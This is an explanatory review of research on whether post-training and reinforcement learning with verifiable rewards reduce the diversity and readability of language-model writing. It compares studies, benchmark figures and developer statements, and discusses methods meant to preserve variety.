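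Karouzos and colleagues tested whether written reasoning causes the narrowing by starting each of the Think models' replies with an empty reasoning section, which made the models skip the reasoning. Diversity hardly changed on GSM8K or PRISM and rose a little for stories, from 0.199 to 0.245. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that users can't reverse it by turning reasoning off.

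This holds for most tasks, but the paper overstates the result by reporting no recovery on any of them. For all three kinds of summary, the finished Think model's outputs were roughly twice as diverse when it answered without reasoning. The summaries also got worse. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, their win rate against the reference summaries fell from 98% to 50%.

### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

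The RL-Zero models give this study's clearest evidence on whether rewards for checkable tasks narrow other kinds of writing. The mathematics version, trained from the base model on about 13,300 problems, wrote stories that were neither more uniform nor better than the base model's. Their diversity was 0.543, compared with 0.540 for the base model, and the judge preferred them 49.9% of the time. The diversity of its answers to PRISM was 0.393, compared with 0.408 for the base model.

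It is less clear how much the training had changed the model. Accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 56% to 61%, far below Think's 93%. Yet Ettinger and colleagues, using prompts similar to those in training, report a drastic improvement on AIME problems within a few hundred steps, along with a rise in pass@32. The model may therefore use what it learned mainly on prompts that resemble its training tasks, and use little of it when asked for a story.

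A second code model, trained for longer than the first, provides a stronger test. It passed 66% of attempts at HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while the base model passed 2% or 18%, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses. The code model's stories were still as varied as the base model's (0.539), and it won 49.4% of comparisons.

The average of 93% also has exceptions. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models were 44% to 51% less diverse than the base model. But their Vendi scores fell only from 2.2 to about 2.0, so it is unclear how much useful variety they lost.

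Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that pass/fail tests on code reduce a model's diversity more than other rewards do. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and the first code model kept 88%. But the longer-trained code model was more diverse than the first on all eight tasks outside reasoning and code, which is evidence against their suggestion. On Alpaca, for example, it scored 0.314 and the first scored 0.178. With one run of each kind, the gap between 99% and 88% could easily be due to chance or to other differences between the runs.

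Keeping the base model's variety is not always an advantage. Base models tend to wander off the subject or continue past the end of an answer, and both raise diversity scores. RL-Zero models keep much of this behaviour, so 93% probably overestimates the useful variety they retain.

### Removed errors and lost correct answers

On tasks with an answer key, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers alone, which shows how much of the loss came only from removing mistakes. The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. IFEval contains requests with checkable constraints, and MBPP is another set of programming problems. The last column divides the drop in diversity among correct answers by the drop among all answers.

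| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

(The paper's text gives lower shares, including 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP, but puts the tasks in the same order.)

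Nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval came from programs that didn't work, but removing failures accounted for almost none of the loss on IFEval. IFEval is the task in the table closest to ordinary writing, since a model can meet a word limit in many ways. This suggests that removing errors explains little of the loss of variety in prose, although stories and advice have no answer key to check this against.

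Correct programs also became more alike in structure. On MBPP, their structural difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.93 for the base model, 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think. It was 0.89 for the first RL-Zero code model, so training on code alone removed little of this variety.

The split between errors and good alternatives is only approximate. A trained model solves more problems than its base model, so the two sets of correct answers don't cover the same questions. A base model can also give the right number and then ramble, which makes its correct answers look more varied than its methods are.

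*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, it found that preference-tuned models retain more diversity among high-quality answers. This need not conflict with the table, because the result depends on whether one measures how different the good answers are from each other or how many distinct ones there are. Suppose a base model gives 4 good answers out of 16, all different, and a tuned model gives 16 good answers of 6 kinds. The tuned model's good answers are more alike on average, but they include six distinct useful ideas instead of four.

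### Voting among repeated answers

Lost variety has a practical cost when users sample a model several times and take the most common answer. Suppose a model has a 0.7 chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt. With 15 independent attempts, the chance that at least 8 are right is

Σ C(15, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 8 to 15,

which is about 95%. If all 15 attempts are identical, they are right or wrong together, and the vote is right only 70% of the time.

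Karouzos and colleagues found a similar contrast on GSM8K. Voting among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, about the accuracy of a single answer from Instruct. Think gained only 0.4 points from voting. They attribute the small gain to Think's near-identical answers, but Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve.

Comparing models at equal accuracy is more informative. On algebra problems, the RL-Zero mathematics model and the Think model without reasoning both got about 49% right on a single attempt. Voting added 15 points to the RL-Zero model's accuracy and 7 to Think's. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were also about twice as diverse as Think's.

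Voting also works better when the wrong answers differ from each other, so better voting results don't necessarily come from diversity among correct answers. If 6 of 16 attempts give the right number and the other 10 each give a different wrong one, the right number wins with well under half the votes. Whether the correct attempts use the same method or different ones doesn't affect the vote.

Voting also lowered accuracy for every model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception. The base model's accuracy fell too, from 10.0% to 8.6%, so the problem doesn't require diversity collapse, though Karouzos and colleagues conclude that collapse amplifies such errors.

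### The same stages in OLMo 2

All these results come from one family of small models, with a single training run for each version. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) provide a check using the previous generation, OLMo 2, also with 7 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers per prompt, at temperature 1.0, from the base model and from the model after each stage.

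Their measure needs no embeddings. A separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, reads nine answers to a prompt and then predicts the tenth. If the answers share ideas or phrasing, the tenth comes as little surprise. The score is

D = C × a

where a is the surprise that remains, in bits per byte, averaged over different orders of the answers. C is a coherence factor that falls when individual answers look implausible, so that random text doesn't count as diverse. The table gives the average scores on two sets of open-ended prompts.

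| Prompts | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

Fine-tuning caused 76% of the total drop in diversity on AlpacaEval and 63% on NoveltyBench, while RLVR caused about 3% and 5%, respectively. Measures of lexical and semantic diversity followed a similar pattern.

OLMo 2 came out in November 2024, before DeepSeek R1, so its loss of diversity at the fine-tuning stage can't come from imitating R1, as some of Olmo 3's might. Its reinforcement learning also appears to have relied more exclusively on verifiable rewards than Olmo 3's. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a reward given only for correct answers, and reports that the 13-billion-parameter version trained on mathematics and on prompts with constraints. If the smaller model was trained similarly, rewards for checkable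 tasks made a finished chat model's open-ended answers only slightly more uniform.

Khoriaty and colleagues treat the comparison between DPO and RLVR as exploratory because it was not among the three they planned in advance, although the small drop appeared on both sets of prompts. They also limited answers to 100 tokens, so the test covers only openings and would miss a habit such as ending every essay the same way. In Zhou and Li's number puzzles, however, most of the narrowing occurred in the opening. The drop from the base model to SFT may partly reflect cleaner prose, because a base model's erratic text is harder to predict even when its ideas are ordinary.

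### A different pattern inside the model

Li, Agrawal and colleagues seem to find the opposite in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (NeurIPS 2025). They studied Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model that went through the same three stages. They fed it 15,000 passages of web text and recorded the list of numbers its last layer produced at the end of each passage, rather than comparing its answers. They then used the same entropy formula as the Vendi score to calculate the effective number of directions in which these lists varied. SFT and DPO increased this number, and RLVR reduced it.

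This measure shows how differently the model represents different passages. A model could represent each request differently and still give only one stock answer to each, so the measure can't establish that RLVR is the stage that narrows the variety of a model's output, or that SFT broadens it. Li, Agrawal and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational. Their direct evidence that RLVR reduces variety in the output comes from one mathematics competition, AMC 2023. After 2,400 training steps, the model solved more of the competition's problems than the DPO model it started from when both had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when both had 256.

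## The writing of released models and what their makers say about it

Most people know AI writing from finished products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can measure how repetitive these models' writing is and whether it has changed over the years, but the evidence about causes is indirect and includes developers' statements.

### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the small Olmo Think model for 5,000 stories each, using plain requests such as "Write a story". Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the word "lighthouse", and seven occupations, including keeper, clockmaker and librarian. More than half mentioned a lighthouse. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

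Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words because they were so common in these stories, which partly explains the 88.3% but can't explain the gap between the stories and other fiction. The table shows how often three of the words occur per million words.

| Text | "Elias" | "Elara" | "lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contemporary novels | 2.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in Olmo 3's pre-training data | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
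| Fiction in Olmo 3's post-training data | 52.7 | 108 | 10.1 |
| Stories from the four models | 2,428 | 1,221 | 3,005 |

In their abstract, Hamilton and Mimno point to preference data as the source of these words, but their counts only partly support this. Among the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, 3.0% of those used for supervised fine-tuning contain one of the 11 words, compared with 8.0% of the preferred answers used for DPO and 10.9% of those in the reinforcement learning data. But the fine-tuning set is so much larger that it contains about two-thirds of all the stories with these words. Olmo wrote its own answers during reinforcement learning, so it wasn't trained to imitate the stories in that stage's files. Only Olmo's data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno can only presume that the other three companies used similar data.

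In total, about 4% of Olmo's post-training stories contain one of the words. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the models don't simply copy the dominant patterns in their training data. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and towards whatever harmless material remains.

The 4% may also understate the influence of the lighthouse stories. Many of the other stories are fan fiction about cartoon or video-game characters, and a user who asks for those characters won't get a story about Elias. When the request is only "Write a story", the model chooses everything itself. The paper doesn't give the more relevant figure, which is the share of lighthouse stories among answers to requests that are just as open-ended.

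### Model stories beside human ones

A model that repeats itself might still be no more repetitive than people answering the same request. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) tested this by having ten models write stories for 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories in response to prompts. Annotators then read one story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative.

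When a model had written the first story, the annotators chose a different model's story over a person's 91% of the time. When a person had written the first story, the annotators still chose a model's story over another person's 73% of the time, though that figure is based on only 11 sets of stories.

For a larger comparison, D K and Hatzel used GPT-5 to extract each story's themes, actions and outcomes, then measured how similar these were between stories. This method agreed with the annotators 82% of the time. For nearly all the larger models, a second story by the same model was the closer match to the first in 80% to 90% of its comparisons. For human writers, a second human story was the closer match in only 31%.

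That contrast is a little unfair to the models. It compares stories by one model with stories by different people, and one person writing twice might also repeat a favourite plot. Each human story had also received at least 100 upvotes, and popular stories may be more inventive than typical ones. Comparing different models with each other avoids the first problem, and their stories were still much closer to one another than to people's.

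D K and Hatzel suggest that the leading models have converged on an average story. In a separate comparison of only those models and human writers, a person's story was usually closer to a model's than to another person's. In the comparison with small Olmo models, a person's story was about as close to a model's as to another person's. On this reading, better models write stories nearer the middle of the human range, and each story may please its reader although the collection is dull. The results for the three Olmo versions also fit the stage-by-stage results. The fine-tuned-only version repeated itself least, and the DPO and reinforcement learning versions closely resembled each other.

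### Agreement between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim that different models give similar answers. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests people had made to a chatbot, then had more than 70 models each answer 100 of them 50 times. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began an advertisement with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

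Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject, a language and a rough length, so they score as more similar even if neither copies the other's ideas.

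Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as one likening time to a river and another likening it to a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of all pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the convergence is real but smaller than it first appears. *Artificial Hivemind* now accepts part of this criticism and describes the unrelated pairs as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline.

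Counting ideas directly still shows heavy concentration. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river, as did 90.2% of the answers from Jiang and colleagues' models. But time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects tested, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might also cluster there. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this in a small pilot with paid online participants, but set the results aside because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. D K and Hatzel did compare models with people, on short stories, and found the models' stories clearly less varied.

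### Shared meaning and separate habits

An embedding score also misses differences that readers notice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings for meaning and only 0.14 with those for form. Matching the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation for meaning to 0.61.

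They then compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts with 25 measures, covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. For each measure they calculated

N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

where the random distance comes from pairs of answers drawn across all prompts and models. N is 1 if two models' answers are no further apart than two answers from one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as a random pair.

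| Measure | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.81 |
| Shared runs of words (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| Stock openings | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.12 |
| Stock closings | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.10 |

Qiu and colleagues summarize the pattern as models saying similar things in different words. In their openings and closings, random pairs of answers, drawn across both prompts and models, are hardly further apart than two models' answers to the same prompt. Whether an answer opens or closes with a stock phrase therefore depends mostly on which model wrote it and very little on the question. Someone who uses one model every day would notice this sameness.

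The same study followed five families of open models, comparing one release per family from each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. The largest change was in closings, where the distance between models rose by 169%.

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to compare three years of releases and reported a significant fall in diversity. Qiu and colleagues' results qualify that finding, because although the embedding distance between models fell by 10%, the distance measured by matching sentences rose by 9.6%. Newer models seem to share more of their general subject matter but less of the detail.

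Repetition within each model grew during the same years that RLVR spread, as critics of that training would expect. But the models also changed in size, design and training data, and Qiu and colleagues say the trend can't be attributed to any single factor. They compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 after each stage of post-training. The embedding distance between the two fell from 0.252 after fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO, then only slightly, to 0.164, after RLVR.

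### Prose that is hard to read

Some complaints about recent models are more about their writing being hard to read than about it all sounding the same. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slower reading. These include nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), stacks of nouns ("reader-patience budget"), relative clauses that omit "that", and lifeless things described with verbs for living ones ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail").

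They collected conversations, coding sessions and school essays from nine leading or near-leading models, and some of the same kinds of text from five small open models. All nine paired inanimate subjects with lively verbs more often than human writers did, and used more pairs of words that never occur together in ordinary text. The human texts were only a rough match for the models' conversations and coding sessions, because they came from film subtitles and from posts on StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. The human essays were a closer match, since students had written them on the same topics.

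As a second check, Clark and colleagues machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. Most of the difficult features became less common, so the models could have said the same things more simply. Machine translation tends to favour common phrasing whoever wrote the original, but it had little or no effect on the rate of rare word pairs in text from the small Llama models and the Olmo base model. Within the Olmo family, the effect on rare word pairs grew from the base model to Instruct and again to Think. This order is consistent with reasoning training harming the writing, but Think was also trained to imitate other reasoning models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the imitation.

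The study shows that the models use constructions known to be difficult, but it doesn't show how much comprehension suffers, because no one was asked to read the texts. Its findings also make "flat" a poor description of this prose. A model can combine words in stranger ways than people do and still use the same strange constructions in every answer.

Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is pressure to pack information into few words while solving problems, with no human reader to satisfy. To test whether such pressure can change grammar, they used GRPO to train a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each event had a longer and a shorter correct wording, for example with or without "that". When the reward included a length penalty and there was no KL penalty, the model learned in every run to use the shorter wording almost always. This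 tendency carried over to phrases absent from the training data, such as "sure that", but to only one of four less closely related constructions.

The runs without a length penalty are more relevant to rewards for correctness. With no KL penalty either, the model's preference for the shorter wording ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. Rewarding correct sentences left the choice of wording largely to chance, much as in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with "1" and "2", and didn't push the model towards dense prose. The experiment shows that a length penalty can make a model's English more compressed. Clark and colleagues describe their suggestion that verifiable rewards have done this to commercial models as speculation.

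### What developers and investors say

At a meeting with developers in January 2026, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

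An executive has little reason to invent a fault in his own product, so Altman's admission is good evidence that the writing had become worse. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because he described a choice about where to put effort and did not mention rewards for code damaging prose. Neglect is also a more comfortable explanation for a company to give, since it implies that the company can fix the problem when it chooses.

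OpenAI had already trained a model to write fiction, which The Week describes in *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing*. Altman praised the model, though its sample story divided readers. Since OpenAI didn't release the model, outsiders can't tell whether training it for fiction made it worse at other tasks.

Jared Friedman, a partner at the startup investor Y Combinator, makes the stronger claim that the rewards that make models good at code "actively flatten voice and style". He writes this in *Requests for Startups*, a list of companies the firm would like to fund in its Winter 2027 round. He calls the problem structural and concludes that it leaves room for a new company. He gives no evidence, and an investor looking for founders has an interest in describing a gap in the market as permanent. Friedman also argues that the big laboratories will always put coding ahead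 of style if they have to choose, which could be true even if rewards for code did no harm to prose.

Nathan Lambert, who led post-training for the Olmo models and wrote the RLHF Book, gives the most detailed account from inside the field, in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*. He agrees that the problem is structural but doesn't list rewards for code among its causes. He argues that style is hard to measure and competes with many other goals in preference training. Averaging many people's preferences removes the quirks that give writing a voice. Raters are often paid a fixed amount per answer, so they have a reason to pass over rich prose that takes longer to read. Companies also train models to be neutral, while good writers tend to have opinions.

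Lambert adds that no company would give up math or coding ability for slightly better prose, because there is little money in better prose. His example is GPT-4.5, which he says was only lightly fine-tuned and wrote slightly better. OpenAI soon withdrew it because it was slow and expensive. This makes GPT-4.5 an awkward baseline for GPT-5.2, because if the older model was much larger, some of the decline users noticed may come from the difference in size.

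### Whether later models write better

Later in 2026 there were some signs of improvement. Clark and colleagues found fewer difficult constructions in Claude Opus 5.5 than in Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and eight of the differences exceeded the margin of error. In September, Sudowrite, which sells a writing tool to novelists, said in *New AI Model* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra "sounds a bit more human than prior GPTs" in its early tests. Sudowrite had just added the model to its product, and said it still had much to learn about how Astra handles long fiction.

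OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes a customer who praises the model's writing, but the customer is referring to its reports on software tests. OpenAI also says it trained Astra to include only the context that matters for a task. That could make answers easier to read, or denser if it goes too far.

Friedman wrote that current models still sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025. He could be right even if the reports of improvement are also right, because a model can become easier to read while reusing the same names, plots and closing phrases. None of those reports measured how much the writing varied.

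### Interference, neglect, preference data or tired readers

The complaints have at least four possible explanations, and more than one may apply. If reinforcement learning on code and mathematics interferes with writing, more of it should make prose steadily more uniform or harder to read, all else being equal. The controlled runs so far suggest otherwise, but they used small models and short training. A large developer could settle the question by taking a leading model from just before reinforcement learning, training copies of it on code for different lengths of time, and asking readers to compare the copies' writing without knowing which was which.

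If developers have merely neglected the writing, they should be able to improve it without losing ability in code. If the reward interferes with the writing, the improvement should reduce coding ability somewhat or fade when training on code resumes. Developers can remove a habit they dislike. OpenAI tuned its coding tool Codex to stop making unexpected references to goblins, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman just dropped a big hint that GPT-6 is coming soon*, though one odd word is much easier to remove than a style. The changes in Opus 5.5 also suggest that models can progress without the difficult constructions.

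Neglect, however, explains why writing would stop improving better than why it would get worse, because a skill that nobody works on should stay where it was. University of Essex's *AI creativity may have peaked and could be getting worse* (2025) describes tests that found no overall gain in creativity over two years, which fits neglect. But the same tests found a decline in GPT-4, and Altman accepted that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than GPT-4.5. A real decline needs another cause, such as a smaller model, less attention to style in the preference data, or interference.

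If preference data causes the familiar habits, they should appear during preference tuning, before any reward for correct answers, and should change when the data changes. Anyone could check this by asking each intermediate version of Olmo 3 for a story a thousand times and noting when lighthouses start to appear. Only 548 of the preferred answers contain the 11 words, and retraining the model without those answers would show whether they matter. Lambert's account fits this explanation, and so does the finding that Olmo's stories became more alike after DPO. Preference data is a weaker explanation for dense, difficult prose. Clark and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training on human feedback rewarded longer answers, so it is unlikely to have made the prose more compressed. Repetitive plots and hard sentences may therefore have different causes.

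Readers may also have changed. According to an article published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, about two years after ChatGPT's release, the models' output might have got worse, but it was more likely that "we have become less forgiving". To test this, researchers could mix saved answers from 2024 with new ones and show them, unlabelled, to heavy users and to people who have rarely used a chatbot. If only the heavy users dislike the old answers, the readers have changed. Reader fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because Qiu and colleagues measured changes in the texts. But they also found that each model now repeats itself more, which would make any reader tire of it sooner.

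## Attempts to keep diversity while training for correctness

Researchers have tried to keep models varied by changing the reward, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the starting model itself or the user's prompt. The results also help identify what causes the narrowing. If a model trained with a modified reward becomes as accurate as one trained the usual way but keeps more variety, rewarding correct results doesn't inevitably narrow a model's answers, and the cause is something else in the training method. The models must be compared at equal accuracy, because a model that has learned less has usually kept more of its variety anyway. A failed attempt is weaker evidence about the cause, since the method may have been a poor one.

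### A higher reward for unusual good answers

A pass/fail reward allows a model to keep several correct solutions but doesn't encourage it to. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Darling, a method that gives a good answer a higher reward when it differs from the model's other attempts.

The model first writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a classifier decides for each pair whether the two mean the same thing. For ordinary requests, the classifier learned from pairs that people had labelled. For mathematics, a language model labelled pairs of solutions instead. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and

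reward = quality × diversity

A wrong answer has a quality of zero, so it gets no reward however original it is. The earlier group of eight attempts had two correct algebraic solutions, one correct geometric solution and five wrong answers unlike any of the correct ones. The geometric solution differs from all seven other attempts and gets a reward of 1, while each algebraic solution differs from six of the seven and gets 0.86. Darling subtracts the group's average reward, 0.34, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.66 for the geometric solution, +0.52 for each algebraic solution and −0.34 for each wrong answer.

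The change is larger when every attempt succeeds. Ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal from such a group. With seven algebraic solutions and one geometric one, Darling gives geometry an advantage of +0.75 and algebra −0.11, so training makes a correct method less likely because it is common. If p is the share of algebraic solutions, the expected reward is 2p(1 − p), which is highest at an even split. Darling therefore favours equal use of both methods, even if one is much easier to follow.

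Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on open-ended requests by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 prompts from chatbot users. The quality score came from a model of human preferences. In the table, AlpacaEval 2 measures quality, and the third column gives the average number of answers per prompt that differ in meaning.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Different answers | Distinct runs of four words |
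|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting chat model) | 31.9 | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6 | 2.28 | 94.1% |
| Darling with the division | 51.6 | 3.35 | 94.9% |
| Darling | 55.2 | 5.49 | 96.0% |

GRPO removed more than half of the different answers while barely changing the variety of wording. Darling kept them all and scored higher on quality. But Darling both adds a diversity reward and drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the main comparison between them doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The diversity reward raised the number of different answers from 2.08 to 3.35, and dropping the division raised it further to 5.49. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny, noisy differences between scores, which can outweigh the diversity reward.

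The classifiers used in training and testing learned from the same human labels, so the model may have learned what that kind of classifier counts as different. One example also suggests a drawback. A user asked for a single suggestion of where to shop for a leather wallet, without the reasoning behind it. Before training with Darling, the larger, 70-billion-parameter model recommended Amazon in all four of its answers. Afterward, it named three different shops in four answers but justified each at length, against the user's request.

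A preference model supplied the quality score in this experiment, so it is weak evidence about rewards for correctness. The mathematics experiment is more relevant because a program marked each answer right or wrong. On four recent competitions, GRPO raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 14.3% to 23.4%, and Darling raised it to 26.9%. Pass@128 rose from 50.2% to 53.4% with GRPO and to 61.0% with Darling. The 14-billion-parameter version also did better on both measures with Darling than with GRPO. A model trained with a reward for correctness can therefore solve a wider range of problems, and in this case Darling improved accuracy too. However, these scores don't measure how many different correct methods the model kept.

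Results depend heavily on how a method measures diversity. When Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of unusual word sequences, the model often earned the bonus by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. Its pass@1 was slightly lower than GRPO's.

### Practising old answers

DPH-RL changes the KL penalty and keeps the reward the same. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual penalty, reverse KL, does too little to stop a model from dropping answers it used to give. Reverse KL averages over the answers the current model writes, whereas forward KL averages over the answers the starting model wrote.

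Suppose a model began by giving correct answer A 75% of the time and correct answer B 25%. If B's share falls to 1%, reverse KL is 0.24 and forward KL is 0.60, using natural logarithms. If B's share falls to one in a million, reverse KL rises only to 0.29, while forward KL reaches 2.9 and keeps growing as B gets rarer. In practice the difference is even greater, because trainers estimate reverse KL from the model's current answers, which no longer include B.

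GX-Chen and colleagues proved that neither direction of KL guarantees variety at the optimum. DPH-RL may still help because it changes the path to the optimum. Before training, the starting model attempts each problem eight times. Problems it nearly always solves go into a rehearsal set, each with one stored correct answer, and a penalty discourages the model from making those answers less likely. The other problems get ordinary reinforcement learning with no penalty. In effect, the forward-KL version has the model practise its own old answers. Another version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL.

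Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write SQL database queries, then tested it on mathematics and on Bird, a set of such queries. The mathematics column averages results from six tests that allow 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

| Training on SQL | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 52.4 |
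| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 60.2 |

DPH-RL was more accurate than GRPO and kept more of the starting model's range, which again suggests that the training recipe causes part of the loss. Some loss remained on Bird, where every method in the table ended below the starting model's pass@16. When the researchers put all the training problems into both sets, pass@16 rose to 76.6, but single-attempt accuracy dropped to 57.4, below GRPO's. Zhou and Li blended early and late checkpoints, which also recovered only part of the lost coverage.

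Forward and reverse KL gave almost the same results on Bird itself, and the choice between them mattered mainly for mathematics. Training on database queries with plain GRPO lowered the model's mathematics score by 8 points, so the harm from a narrow reward can spread to a different checkable task. The tests don't show whether the model became less varied at mathematics or just worse at it, and none of them involved writing.

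Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor result for reverse KL to its tendency to settle on one likely solution, but that doesn't explain why it did worse than having no penalty. Yue and colleagues saw a similar drop with a small KL penalty, so the effect may be real, though nobody has explained it.

### Starting from a more varied model

In the Olmo models, most of the variety disappeared before reinforcement learning began, so changes to the earlier stages may help more. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) changed preference tuning so that a preferred story counts for more when it differs from the other stories written for the same prompt. Its best model, with 8 billion parameters, matched the diversity of a collection of human stories, with quality similar to GPT-4o's. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training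 Mode Collapse* (2026) changed supervised fine-tuning instead, using annotations to anchor the meaning of answers. For stories, its largest model closed about 85% of the diversity gap with the base model.

*CreativeInstruct* combines a base model and a chat model to make its training examples. The base model writes most of the words that have many plausible alternatives, and the chat model writes the more predictable words and the punctuation. Markers show which passages came from the base model. The chat model then trains on 12,000 of these texts, and afterwards inserts the markers itself.

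With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the Vendi score for stories from 2.9 to 4.7. Distinct names rose from 18% to 37% of all the names in stories written for the same prompt, a relevant measure because so many characters are called Elias or Elara. But an automated judge's score for relevance fell from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5. Human annotators found the new model's sets of stories more creative in 70.3% of comparisons but more diverse in only 57.4%, and the diversity result could be due to chance.

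The mathematics experiment is harder to interpret than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers gave an ordinary Qwen3 8B chat model and a CreativeInstruct version the same GRPO training on competition problems.

| Starting model | MATH, before and after | AMC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 37.4 to 40.9 | 43.2 to 43.8 |
| CreativeInstruct | 42.4 to 45.9 | 42.8 to 47.8 |

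The gain of about 5 points on MATH that the summary attributes to the varied start was already there before reinforcement learning, and both models then improved by 3.5 points. The varied model learned more only on AMC. That is consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning works better when a model tries different approaches, but the evidence comes from a single benchmark, and the comparison reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model stayed varied.

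*PRISM* (2026), a method unrelated to the dataset of the same name, trains a model to produce different kinds of answer on demand in mathematics and code. According to the paper, reinforcement learning from this starting point preserved diversity, which collapsed after standard fine-tuning. If so, whether the same kind of reward narrows a model's answers can depend on how the model was trained beforehand.

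### Plans, rules and literary quality

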